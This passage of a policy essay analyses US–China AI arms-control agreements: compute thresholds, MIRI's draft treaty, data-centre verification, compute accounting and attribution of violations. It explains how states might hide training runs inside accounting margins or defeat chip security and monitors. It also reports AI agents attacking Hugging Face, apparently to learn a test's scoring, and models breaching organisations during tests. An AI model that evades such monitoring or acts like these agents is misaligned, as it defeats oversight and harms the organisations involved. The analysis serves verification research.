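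The AI Act uses a compute threshold as the starting point for classifying a model, but the final classification can differ. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it does not pose the risks the law is concerned with, and the European Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing those risks. The law defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so that standard rises as the technology improves, while the compute threshold stays the same until the Commission amends it.

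An explanatory passage in the act says that pre-training (the first large stage), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning before a model's release all count toward its training total. The company in the last example would therefore have a total of at least 1.1 × 10^26 operations. The passage leaves some doubt about whether training after release counts. Guidelines the Commission published in July 2025 address this by treating later development by the same company as part of the same model's life.

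The guidelines use another rule when a different company modifies the model. That company generally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. Three companies could modify the model in turn, each using 9 × 10^24 operations, and the total would be almost twice the original compute although none of them had exceeded the threshold. Small modifications can also make a large difference, as Davidson and colleagues found, so the one-third threshold is convenient but does not reliably measure added risk.

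These imperfections are tolerable partly because EU institutions can correct them. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, but the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the law. The United States and China would have no such court unless they agreed to create one, so they would need to put more of the counting rules in the agreement itself.

### A draft agreement to prevent superintelligence

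Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California organisation that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, published a draft treaty with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt the development of more capable general AI.

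**Superintelligence.** The draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a system meets this definition. The draft avoids this problem with a presumption that unauthorised development above the agreement's limits is an attempt to create superintelligence. A compute limit therefore decides most cases, and a government accused of a violation could not defend itself by saying that it was building something harmless.

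Parties would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. They would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations before starting them. The definition of a training run includes fine-tuning and other methods of adjusting a model's parameters, so a developer could not claim that only the first stage was training.

A separate limit of 10^23 operations applies to post-training, the training done after the first large stage. Further training of a model that existed before the agreement also counts as post-training. Otherwise, a developer could keep improving the powerful models it already has.

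However, the lower limit on post-training makes the boundary between stages important. Suppose a new model receives 8 × 10^23 operations of pre-training and 1.5 × 10^23 of post-training. Its total is below 10^24, but its post-training exceeds the 10^23 limit. If the developer had done all the work in pre-training, it would have needed to report the run but would not have exceeded a limit. Developers already call work between the two stages "mid-training", and a government could argue that this counts as pre-training to keep a project under the post-training limit. A limit on each post-training run also needs a rule for repeated runs, since ten runs of 9 × 10^22 add up to nine times the permitted amount.

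The coalition's technical body could make exceptions for larger training runs for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine if it considered them safe. A ban without exceptions would block useful work that has little to do with general AI. But a large model trained on biology might help design both medicines and weapons, and the parties would have to trust the technical body to decide whether the benefit outweighs the risk.

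The draft restricts research that would make AI more capable or its development more efficient. It also restricts work on training methods that run on scattered or ordinary computers, on alternatives to current machine learning, and on better AI chips. Some of this research would make violations of the agreement harder to detect.

The restrictions on research are the hardest part of the draft to interpret. A method for finding errors in a model's reasoning could make the model safer, but a developer could also use it to make the model more capable. A mathematician who discovers a faster way to multiply large tables of numbers has improved AI training whether or not she intended to. The draft would let the technical body sort restricted research into work that needs monitoring and work that parties must prohibit. That is more workable than listing every dangerous idea in advance, but it leaves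 future officials to decide most of what the ban means.

Graybeal's advice on SALT was to word limits precisely and duties generally, which only partly helps here. The research ban needs general language because a precise list would point researchers to whatever it omitted. But research is also one of the things the agreement limits, so scientists need to know which projects are legal. Published examples and advance rulings on individual projects would help, if researchers could request a ruling without revealing their ideas to a rival.

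**Revising the limits.** The agreement could include a procedure for the technical body to change the compute thresholds, so that the parties wouldn't have to negotiate a new treaty each time. They would still need rules for the transition. If the limit fell from 10^24 to 5 × 10^23 while a legal run of 8 × 10^23 was under way, its host could reasonably expect to finish it, but other states could object with good reason that it exceeded the new limit.

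It is harder to decide how much authority the technical body should have. If every government must approve a change, the state that benefits most from the old threshold can block it, as either side could in the US–Soviet commission. If a majority can make the change, the United States or China may be bound by a limit it never accepted. A great power might refuse to sign on those terms, or sign and later claim that the body had exceeded its powers. Because the draft also contains an article on enforcement, it is more important that everyone accepts who can declare a breach.

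### Precise numbers and better algorithms

The SS-19 dispute is a reason to define terms numerically, since SALT II settled what "heavy" meant only by using numbers. Developers can also check a plan against a number before spending money on it, and numerical definitions should lead to fewer false alarms.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, consider compute a good first filter but advise against using it alone to decide what safety measures a model needs.

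The main objection to a compute limit is that algorithms improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that pace continued, a model that required 10^26 operations when an agreement was signed would require only 1.25 × 10^25 two years later. The limit would be as clear as before, but a developer could legally build the model it was meant to prevent.

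Negotiators could lower the limit on a schedule, but the correct schedule is uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute required for the same performance halves roughly every 5 to 14 months, so over two years it would fall by a factor of about 3.3 to 28. The schedule could permit dangerous models if the limit falls too slowly, or prohibit models that were acceptable when the parties signed if it falls too quickly.

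MIRI's draft responds partly by banning research that produces better algorithms. If that ban worked, the limit of 10^24 FLOP would stay meaningful for longer. But even if the parties agreed on every compute figure, they could still weaken the limit by interpreting the research ban differently. A new algorithm can also spread as a short document, so lowering the limit afterwards would not undo the discovery.

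A compute threshold is still the best starting point, because a limit based on outcomes or capabilities gives the parties less to agree on before training begins. The threshold should come with a list of what counts towards the total and a procedure for examining unusually capable models below the limit. Negotiators also have to decide what happens when the parties cannot agree on a revision. As with the snapback of sanctions on Iran, the stricter rule could be the default, so that the limit fell each year unless both governments voted to keep it. A state could not then preserve an outdated threshold by refusing to vote. However, the lower limit could force a state with less efficient algorithms to stop work that poses little danger, and its rival would have no reason to vote to keep the old one.

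## What monitoring of AI development could and could not settle

Even if the United States and China agreed on a compute threshold and on what counts towards it, each would still need to find out what the other's data centres were doing. Satellites could find the buildings but not show how the chips inside were being used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines what else governments could use. The RAND working paper draws on existing research and 18 interviews with experts, and had not been formally peer reviewed. It covers large-scale computing, which it defines as using thousands of advanced chips for several months.

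### Declared and undeclared computing

Under their scheme, organisations that own or use large numbers of AI chips would confidentially declare what they have and what they run on it. Inspectors would then check four claims:

- The chips did the work that the organisation declared.
- That work followed the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- The country has no hidden data centres, or scattered collections of chips, large enough for a violation.

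A cheater will look for the weakest of these checks. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 95 percent of the time but a hidden data centre only 20 percent of the time, a state planning a violation will build the data centre, and better sensors at the known sites would add almost nothing.

Baker and colleagues leave the content of the rules to others. Even if all four checks worked perfectly, two governments reading the same accurate records could still disagree about whether synthetic data counts towards a model's total.

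### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers", each a set of similar methods that could, if they worked well, carry out all four checks without help from the other layers.

| Layer | Doubts it could resolve | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which code and data a chip used; whether hidden chips can run forbidden work at all | Limited versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
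| Network taps, which copy data moving between chips | Whether the data fit the declared work | Mostly designs; the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Analog sensors, which measure such things as power use and temperature | Whether the declared work explains how much the chips were used | Research stage, with unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Whether employees know of false declarations or hidden sites | Common in other fields and quick to set up |
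| Interviews with employees | Whether their accounts contradict the declarations | Quick to set up, but people can lie |
| National intelligence | Potentially any of the four claims, without the other state's cooperation | In use already, but other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The first layer gives the most detail. A chip could refuse to start unless it was running approved basic software, and that software could keep a signed record of every job. Its weakness is that the record comes from the same chip that does the work. The chip's designer and manufacturer may be on the cheater's side, and lone researchers with small budgets have broken security features made by leading companies. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The UK AI Security Institute has used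 existing features of this kind in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to test a model's safety confidentially. But those organisations wanted the pilot to work, while a state hiding a violation would try to defeat the chip's security.

Taps and sensors avoid some of these problems, because the two states could design them together and attach them to existing equipment. Taps capture all the traffic only if they sit close to every chip, and they are of little use if the traffic is encrypted and the operator keeps the key. Sensors show how hard a chip is working but not what it is computing. Inspectors would therefore re-run random parts of the declared work on secure computers and compare the results. A developer might still be able to fake results it never computed, and researchers have defences against only some of these fakes.

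Three papers from 2026 address parts of these two layers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives a schematic design for a gateway that would record all traffic into and out of a data centre. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* concerns signals that computers give off unintentionally, such as changes in power use. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* applies a similar idea to the electric current that feeds the chips. It cites measurements on Nvidia H200 chips from tests in which experimenters hid training inside declared work for customers, much as State A did in one version of the invented data-centre dispute.

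These are research projects rather than trials between governments, and a state would have more ways than an experimenter to disguise its work. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect that telling training from other work by power use alone would be difficult if a well-funded state were trying to fool the sensors. They think it might be feasible if inspectors could temporarily see the code and learn what each kind of work looks like on those chips.

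The layers that rely on people are more likely to detect a violation when more people know about it. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its model GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for its Gemini models. If 300 people know of a violation and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 95 percent. With 20 people, it is 18 percent. A government can shrink the group by choosing loyal staff and telling each of them little, and AI systems that take over engineering work would shrink it further. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies regularly send all relevant employees to the inspectors' office for visits of equal length, so that a whistleblower does not stand out.

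Several layers of monitoring are better than one only if they fail independently. Three independent layers that each miss half of all violations would together miss one in eight. But taps and sensors may send their data to the same secure computers for analysis, and anyone who compromised those computers could defeat both layers.

### How soon it could work

Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many AI agreements even if they had to do so very soon. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are less optimistic about the present. They rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort, and possibly within a few years. To make that possible, governments would have to install specialised monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides had checked, where computers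 could examine secret material without revealing it. Harack and colleagues expect rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain difficult to verify even after five years.

The disagreement is mostly about access. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will and point out that inspections can often replace technology that is not ready. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras at once if governments let them in, but most of the other methods need years of research. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that monitoring must protect those secrets. This is the safer assumption for the United States and China. The Soviet Union resisted intrusive inspections for much of the Cold War, and the United States, which had pressed for them, decided during the INF talks that it could not accept unlimited inspections at its own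 sites. AI data centres may hold commercial secrets as well as military ones.

Both groups plan for developers spreading training over many sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may have to monitor data centres with only about 5,000 chips, and they would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for secret buildings. The agreement between these reports is weaker support than it looks because their authors overlap. Scher contributed to both, and Miles Brundage contributed to the reports by Harack and by Baker.

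Tracking also needs an institution that can demand information. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compared 24 tools of the International Atomic Energy Agency with possible equivalents for AI. She rates a public database of news, patents and shipping records as highly feasible, since independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. She rates complete hardware inventories of data centres low, because no international body has the power to require them. Most of the other proposals depend on some form of inventory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would create a body that could demand such information and give it continuous access to declared sites.

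### Accounting for the chips' time

Once inspectors have an inventory, they can use compute accounting, which means checking that the declared uses of a data centre's AI chips add up to what the chips could have done. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40 percent of this maximum. In 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, they perform:

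100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

If inspectors can account for this total to within 5 percent, the margin of error is about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, well below the invented agreement's limit of 10^26. The data centre would need about 19 months to hide a forbidden training run inside the margin. But a state with seven such data centres would have a combined margin of about 1.1 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. It could divide a run just above the limit among them without exceeding the margin at any one.

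Honest errors would usually add up to less than this. If the errors at the seven sites were random and independent, they would partly cancel, and the typical combined error would be about 4.1 × 10^25 (the error at one site times √7). Inspectors should therefore examine the total as well as each site. An excess of nearly 5 percent at all seven would be suspicious, but it would not prove cheating. The inspectors might be using the same wrong assumption everywhere, as the US government did when it applied one geological correction to all its estimates of Soviet nuclear tests.

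The most likely source of such an error is the 40 percent figure. A meter can show how long the chips were active, but not how efficiently they worked. One method Baker and colleagues describe is to assume that the operator worked about as efficiently as anyone could. Suppose inspectors believe 40 percent is the best possible rate for the declared kind of training. If the company's engineers have secretly reached 50 percent, they can finish the declared work in 80 percent of the time and use the rest for another 7.8 × 10^25 operations. If an honest company reaches only 35 percent, its declared work will account for just 87.5 percent of its chip time, causing a false alarm. Assuming a higher rate would catch more cheaters but also flag more honest companies that are merely inefficient.

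Inspectors can narrow the margin by metering each chip instead of each building, though this may require changes to thousands of servers. They can also compare the detailed pattern of power use with the pattern the declared work should produce, which might reveal an unexpectedly efficient method. They could also help slow operators become more efficient, so that fewer set off false alarms. If these measures reduced the error to 1 percent, a state would need 33 data centres of this size to hide a forbidden run in 90 days.

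Another approach leaves the margin as it is but makes the hidden time less useful. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting how much data can leave a small group of chips, for example 128. The group could still answer customers' questions in text, which requires little outside communication, but it could not efficiently join other groups in a large training run.

The lower the limit, the more accurate inspectors must be. In this example, a 5 percent error at a single data centre is about 16 times the 10^24 operations that MIRI's draft treaty would allow for a training run. To rule out one forbidden run there in 90 days, inspectors would have to account for the chips' work to within about 0.3 percent. The draft would therefore also allow restrictions on the connections between chips and have inspectors re-run declared work. A very low limit may be safer in principle, but it requires monitoring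 far more precise than anyone has demonstrated against a state.

### What to do with an ambiguous finding

Suppose inspectors cannot explain 8 percent of a data centre's chip time. In an appendix on ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues list responses that become more burdensome as doubt persists. The first is to ask for an explanation, preferably through a consultative commission. The explanation may be innocent. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, for example, its chips' speed varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day.

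If the answer does not settle the matter, inspectors can begin a focused investigation of the site, company or activity in question. They might interview more employees, assign more analysts or check a larger random sample of the work. Suppose a hidden project makes up 2 percent of the work segments at a site, and inspectors will recognise any segment of it that they check. A sample of 20 segments has a 33 percent chance of including at least one from the project, while a sample of 200 has a 98 percent chance. Checking every data centre this closely all the time would be too expensive, but inspectors could do so at one suspicious site.

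Checking a larger sample helps when inspectors missed something by chance, but not when they have misjudged how efficiently the chips can work, because they will repeat the mistake in every segment. In that case, they may need more intrusive checks. Normally, an automated test would report only whether the work complied. The two sides could let the test release more information, then allow some of the company's own employees to examine the declarations, and finally let foreign inspectors read the code. That last step would probably settle many factual questions, but it would give up the confidentiality that made the agreement acceptable.

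In an emergency, inspectors could demand that the operator switch off some or all of the chips while they investigate. This would stop any violation at the declared site. At $2 per chip-hour, a price Baker and colleagues use in another calculation, idling 100,000 chips for 30 days would waste $144 million of computing time. An innocent company would want compensation, and a rival government might demand a pause just before an important product launch.

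The final option is to impose part of a penalty, or the full penalty only some of the time, without waiting for proof. This is meant to deter a state from building a large violation out of many small, ambiguous ones. It makes sense against a state that keeps using its full margin of error, but it will sometimes punish a state that has complied. The parties would do better to agree beforehand on how much unexplained computing triggers each step, so that they don't have to negotiate the standard of proof during an accusation.

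### Why better monitoring may not bring agreement

Every step up this scale reveals more about the country under inspection. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that this could make stronger monitoring self-defeating. He considers an agreement between the United States and China much like the invented one. To check a run, inspectors might need information about a site's chips, connections and workload. The same information could also show them how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power, where it has bottlenecks and which sites work for the armed forces.

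In his view, AI makes this worse because the same tools that detect a hidden training run can extract secrets from reports that look harmless. A series of simple compliance statements might show how often a company runs experiments. An analyst could combine them with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers, or keep them until better tools are available. A cautious government would have to consider what its rival might learn from the data years later.

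Daley describes a feedback loop in which a state that fears spying restricts access, leaving its rival unsure whether the state is complying. The rival asks for more access, and the agreement's opponents within the rival state can cite the remaining doubt to demand a stricter standard. That standard would require still more intrusive checks, which would make the first state more afraid. Daley builds on Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security, but adds that a technical improvement can itself start another round of the loop.

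Nobody can test this argument on an AI agreement because none with such monitoring exists. The history of arms control partly supports it. Iraq restricted inspectors for reasons that had little to do with weapons, and its rivals treated the restrictions as evidence of guilt. But the loop is not inevitable, since the INF Treaty's missile-factory sensor reduced both doubt and exposure. A data centre is a harder case because it may do many kinds of work at once. Governments could make monitoring easier by keeping secret projects in separate buildings, and Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. The other side would then need some assurance about what happens in those buildings.

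Daley wants the inspected state to be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed, and he proposes that the two countries test equipment together before their negotiating positions become fixed. Seismologists did something similar for the nuclear test-ban treaty, but their work took two decades. Daley also notes that researchers have measured and reduced information leakage in six limited verification tasks. These results are a start, but they do not show that a whole monitoring system could withstand a foreign intelligence service.

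### Checking records without handing them over

Supporters of privacy-preserving verification reply that inspectors can learn whether a company complied without seeing its secrets. A working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, describes a detailed plan. Network taps would copy a data centre's traffic and convert it into hashes, which are short strings of characters computed from the data. Anyone who has a piece of data can check whether it produces a particular hash, but recovering the data from the hash is impractical. The foreign inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the company would keep the data.

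Later, the inspectors would choose some hashes at random. The company would have to load the matching data into a sealed computer system inside its own building. Each country would supply its own computers for this system, and both sets would re-run the work and test it against the rules. The system would release a short result only if both sets produced the same answer. If 1 percent of the records described forbidden work and inspectors checked 500 of them, they would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one.

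This would answer much of Daley's concern if it worked, because inspectors would not take away chip inventories, code or customer data. But the calculation assumes that the taps recorded everything and that re-running the work always exposes a lie. The plan depends on other assumptions that nobody has tested together against a determined state:

- No data enters or leaves the monitored chips except through the taps.
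- Guards, cameras and random inspections prevent anyone from replacing or altering the equipment.
- Each country can build simple computers that it trusts completely, even when its rival has physical access to the site.
- The computers can reproduce the original work closely enough to tell cheating from a rounding error.

The last assumption is more reasonable than it may sound. Baker and colleagues identify six reasons a model might give different answers to the same question, such as the order in which chips add numbers, and find a fairly simple remedy for each. The physical assumptions are harder to assess. An attacker could build a copy of the monitoring system and practise on it in secret, and the draft leaves open how to protect the equipment during manufacture and installation.

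Even a perfect system would have to release its results. One result that says only "compliant" reveals little, but thousands may reveal a pattern. The equipment could also leak information through deliberate faults, so the draft proposes a limit on how many faults the parties will tolerate. Above all, a mismatch between a hash and the data does not show who caused it, since it could come from cheating, faulty software or a cosmic ray that changed one digit in a chip's memory. The draft calls for tests to find the common causes of false alarms and for an agreed investigation to attribute the problem to error or malice, but it does not specify how that investigation would work.

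### Blaming a company or an AI agent

Inspectors may prove that a forbidden training run took place and still not know who ordered it. The host government could say that a private company had deceived it. The company could blame a customer who rented the chips or an AI agent (a model that carries out computer tasks with little supervision). Technical records could show which account started the run, but they would not include an official's spoken instruction.

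Two incidents in 2026 made the excuse about AI agents more believable. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes its agents' attack in July on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The companies acknowledged both incidents, and neither involved an arms control agreement. But a government that had ordered a violation could now cite them as real examples of AI systems doing serious things their developers had not intended.

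Outsiders can sometimes check such a claim. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the behaviour and reasoning of OpenAI's agents and reported in August that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how a test was scored. An investigation like this requires detailed records, which a guilty government could withhold or alter. If monitoring equipment had already sent hashes of the records abroad, later changes would be detectable, but the government could still withhold the originals.

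The size of a violation also affects whether the excuse is credible. The data centre in the accounting example would need 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, and officials would struggle to explain how an agent had occupied 100,000 chips for a month without anyone noticing. Under a limit of 10^24 operations, the same data centre could complete a forbidden run in about seven hours, perhaps overnight, and the excuse would be much easier to believe.

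Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers and host governments to report violations by companies. A provider or government should usually notice a violation on its own equipment or territory before foreign inspectors do, so one that reports promptly is probably innocent and one that stays silent is probably complicit. This rule would give governments a reason to supervise their companies. However, an incompetent regulator may notice nothing and look complicit, while a government that ordered the violation can look innocent by reporting the company as soon as it expects the violation to be discovered.

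The parties could make such excuses less useful by holding each state responsible for all large training runs on its territory, whoever started them. The invented agreement already does this, because it permits a large run only if the host state declares it. An undeclared run would put the state in breach even if a company or an agent had acted alone, and who gave the order would affect only the penalty. An innocent government could show good faith by stopping the run, opening the records and deleting the model. But if the run had already finished, someone might have copied the model, and inspectors could confirm only that the copies they knew about had been deleted.

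## Whether an AI agreement could last under divergent readings

A forbidden model may survive on a drive small enough to carry in a pocket, whereas the Soviet Union could end the Krasnoyarsk dispute by dismantling one radar. This difference is part of a pessimistic argument about AI agreements:

- A state with slightly better AI may be able to turn a small lead into a decisive one.
- A state that cheats may succeed before anyone has confirmed the cheating.
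- Once a model exists, its owner can copy it and nobody can recall the copies.
- The parties therefore cannot tolerate even a modest disagreement about what the rules mean.

If this is right, States A and B could not tolerate two different ways of counting a training run, although the United States and the Soviet Union tolerated two different definitions of a heavy missile.

### Would a small lead be decisive?

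In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no major power would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into dominance. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect the decisive step in widening a lead to be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of designing better AI systems. Suppose a state six months ahead of its rival starts a recursion that makes its research ten times as fast. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader will have done the equivalent of five years' work at the old pace. It might use that advantage to develop weapons its rivals cannot match, or defences that make their nuclear weapons useless.

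Leads in AI have been short so far. Hendrycks and Khoja report criticism from Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who doubt that either country could gain a decisive advantage, because the United States and China are probably only months apart. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, notes that Chinese researchers have been very inventive with far less computing power.

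This record does not refute Hendrycks and Khoja, because they expect recursion to break the pattern. But faster research does not by itself bring military dominance. A new missile defence still needs factories, test flights and trained crews, which take time and are hard to hide, while a new cyber weapon needs much less. A small lead could therefore be decisive, but this is unproven, and it is more plausible for software than for hardware.

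Governments may act on the claim anyway. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that a gap of several months could give a massive advantage and lead a state to strike its rival's AI infrastructure. Fear of such a gap could cause an attack even if the gap would have closed on its own.

### Could cheating succeed before anyone confirmed it?

In a reply to David Abecassis of MIRI, Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. Abecassis thinks it might take only days or weeks. Both are forecasts of something nobody has seen, and an agreement's procedures could be adequate if the process takes months but useless if it takes days.

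MIRI's draft sets short deadlines for those procedures. Under Article XI, a state that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the maximum time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Even so, the 100,000-chip data centre in the accounting example could perform about 1.7 × 10^25 operations in five days, which is 17 times the draft's limit for a training run.

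However, a country could finish a forbidden training run without gaining a decisive lead. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, four times the draft's limit, and did not give China such a lead. A limit set well below the point of danger leaves time to respond after a breach, though better algorithms would shorten that time.

Confirmation can also be slow even when nobody is obstructing it. OpenAI needed four days to trace the disclosed attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, although it had direct access to their records. A foreign government would usually know less. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would struggle to observe one another's progress reliably. Research is especially hard to observe because it can advance through many small steps, none of which is an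 obvious breach.

The pessimists are probably right that a state could complete a small training run or a research project before anyone confirmed it. Their argument is weaker for a run that occupies a large, monitored data centre for weeks.

### Could anyone take a model back?

DeepSeek has published DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI has published gpt-oss-120b, and both models exceed the draft's limit. Anyone could download them, so the pessimists are right that no government can now recall them.

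But a lead is harder to keep when models are easy to copy. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as so lax that a well-resourced state could steal their secrets. If State A secretly trained a better model and State B stole it, State A would have broken the agreement and gained little. State A could protect the model more carefully, but this would slow its work. A model that spreads to everyone no longer gives one state an advantage, but it is still dangerous if criminals can misuse it or if nobody can control it.

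A copy is also of limited use without many chips. Someone with the file can run the model, but running thousands of copies at once takes a data centre, which inspectors could watch, though with difficulty. MIRI's draft acknowledges that it is much easier to check whether chips are training a new model than whether an existing model is doing dangerous work. An agreement that limits only training could therefore survive the release of a model slightly over the limit, but it would have failed in its purpose if that model could already automate AI research.

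### What a larger prize does to a tolerant rule

In the repeated game, two states that have a clear rule and respond only to clear violations can deter cheating that gains up to 5.8 points. Suppose a leader believes that a secret project has a 10 percent chance of producing a lead worth 200 points. The expected gain is 20 points, so this tolerant policy would not deter the leader, even though the leader thinks the project will probably achieve nothing.

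A stricter policy would fail too. Even with perfect alarms, a cheater would lose only 2 points in every later round, a loss with a present value of 18 points when it decides whether to cheat. It would still be tempted by a gain of 20. Because the gain exceeds the loss even when everyone agrees on the rule and detection is certain, unclear wording is not the main problem in this case.

The calculation assumes that the cheater collects its gain at once. Suppose instead that the project brings nothing until it is finished, and that an alarm before then allows the other state to stop it as well as ending the agreement. Let W(n) be the cheater's expected total with n rounds of work left, G the gain from finishing, V the value of the agreement and q the chance of an alarm in each round:

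W(n) = 3 + 0.9 × [(1 − q) × W(n − 1) + q × 10], with W(0) = V + G

Cheating does not pay if W(n) is no greater than V. The table uses the alarm rates from the earlier versions of the game.

| Rounds needed to finish the project | Largest gain deterred: clear rule, response only to clear cases | Largest gain deterred: blurred rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 30.6 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 136 | 17 |

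With a clear rule, the two states can tolerate some doubtful cases and still deter a project worth 20 points if it takes at least two rounds and the other side can stop it, but with a blurred rule they can't deter it even if it takes four. Ambiguity is therefore much more dangerous when the potential gain is large, though a longer project offsets some of that danger. If an advance shortened the project from two rounds to one, the largest gain the clear rule could deter would fall by about two-thirds.

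How much a government expects to gain from cheating depends on what its leaders believe about superintelligence. A government that expects to lose control of it has no reason to build it in secret and would need little deterring. MIRI expects such a loss of control, but judged in 2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to accept a halt. An agreement would be under most strain if one government signed because it feared the technology and the other because it feared falling behind. Even if both read every clause the same way, the second would be more tempted to cheat.

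### How much disagreement four kinds of deal could bear

Most proposals are less restrictive than a halt. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft describes a path that starts with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two countries would then set up secure communication channels and give each other advance notice of major training runs, and only later agree on limits. The table compares four kinds of deal by whether the gains from disputed conduct are small, slow, visible and reversible, the conditions that helped earlier agreements survive.

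| Deal | Small gain? | Slow gain? | Visible conduct? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notifying each other of incidents | Usually | No, silence helps at once | Often only later | Mostly, since a late alert can still help |
| Advance warning of large training runs | Usually | Yes, if the run takes weeks | Yes, if it needs a large data centre | Partly, since the state keeps the model |
| Common safety standards | Varies with their cost | Mostly | Procedures are, their rigour is less so | Partly, unless the developer has published the model |
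| A halt to more capable AI | No | Only if the limit is well below the danger | Large training runs are, research is not | No |

An agreement to report incidents could survive the most disagreement over what it requires. If Beijing thinks Washington should have reported an escaped AI agent, it can complain and the two can amend their list of reportable events. Neither loses much in the meantime. The exception is an incident that looks like an attack, because the affected government may respond before it hears an explanation.

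Advance notice of training runs would suit rivals almost as well. If State A still counted two stages of training separately, State B would miss a notice it expected, ask about it, and learn how State A counts. MIRI's staged path would combine such notices with confidential yearly disclosures about each country's most consequential systems, including their purpose, capabilities and hardware. These exchanges would reveal different readings of "training run" while a mistake would have only minor diplomatic consequences. The two states could then settle the definition before using it in a ban.

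It is harder to predict whether safety standards would last under divergent readings. A developer gains little by carelessly performing a test that takes a day, but it gains a great deal from a loose reading of "adequate testing" if the test delays a product by three months. Companies in the stricter country will then press their government to match the looser one. Standards can therefore survive disagreement where each state would want something similar for its own protection, but they are more fragile where careful developers lose business to careless ones.

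A halt could survive disagreement only about minor points. The parties might argue for years over whether a medical model needs an exemption, as long as inspectors are on site and the model stays on hold until the question is settled. Disagreement about which research the agreement forbids would be dangerous, because a state that read the ban narrowly could make discoveries that other states could not detect or undo.

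### Talking without signing

The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, published the week before the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, advises the United States to talk to China but sign nothing that limits AI. It favours hotlines and voluntary norms, and warns that dialogue can lead to constraints that bind only the honest party. Its examples are the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Japan left before building warships without limits, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly violated.

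The naval example is less alarming than the institute suggests. Japan gave two years' notice, so its rivals knew the limits were ending, and until then every party had avoided the cost of a battleship race. The Soviet programme is better evidence that a state can use a treaty as cover for cheating. However, the United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, so it did not give them up in exchange for a Soviet promise.

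The R Street Institute also says AI has no equivalent to naval tonnage. Training compute is an imperfect equivalent, but inspectors can count chips and large data centres. The institute's argument is more convincing for research, which has no such measure. Its advice is also one-sided, because it considers what the United States could lose under an agreement but not what both countries could lose in an unrestricted race.

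Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace giving his own view, also thinks strong binding agreements are probably impossible for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own security, whatever the other does. Officials and scientists would exchange information about emerging threats and ways to test for dangerous capabilities. They would also share techniques that improve safety much more than capability. For example, he thinks the United States should want even an adversary to adopt a method that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable.

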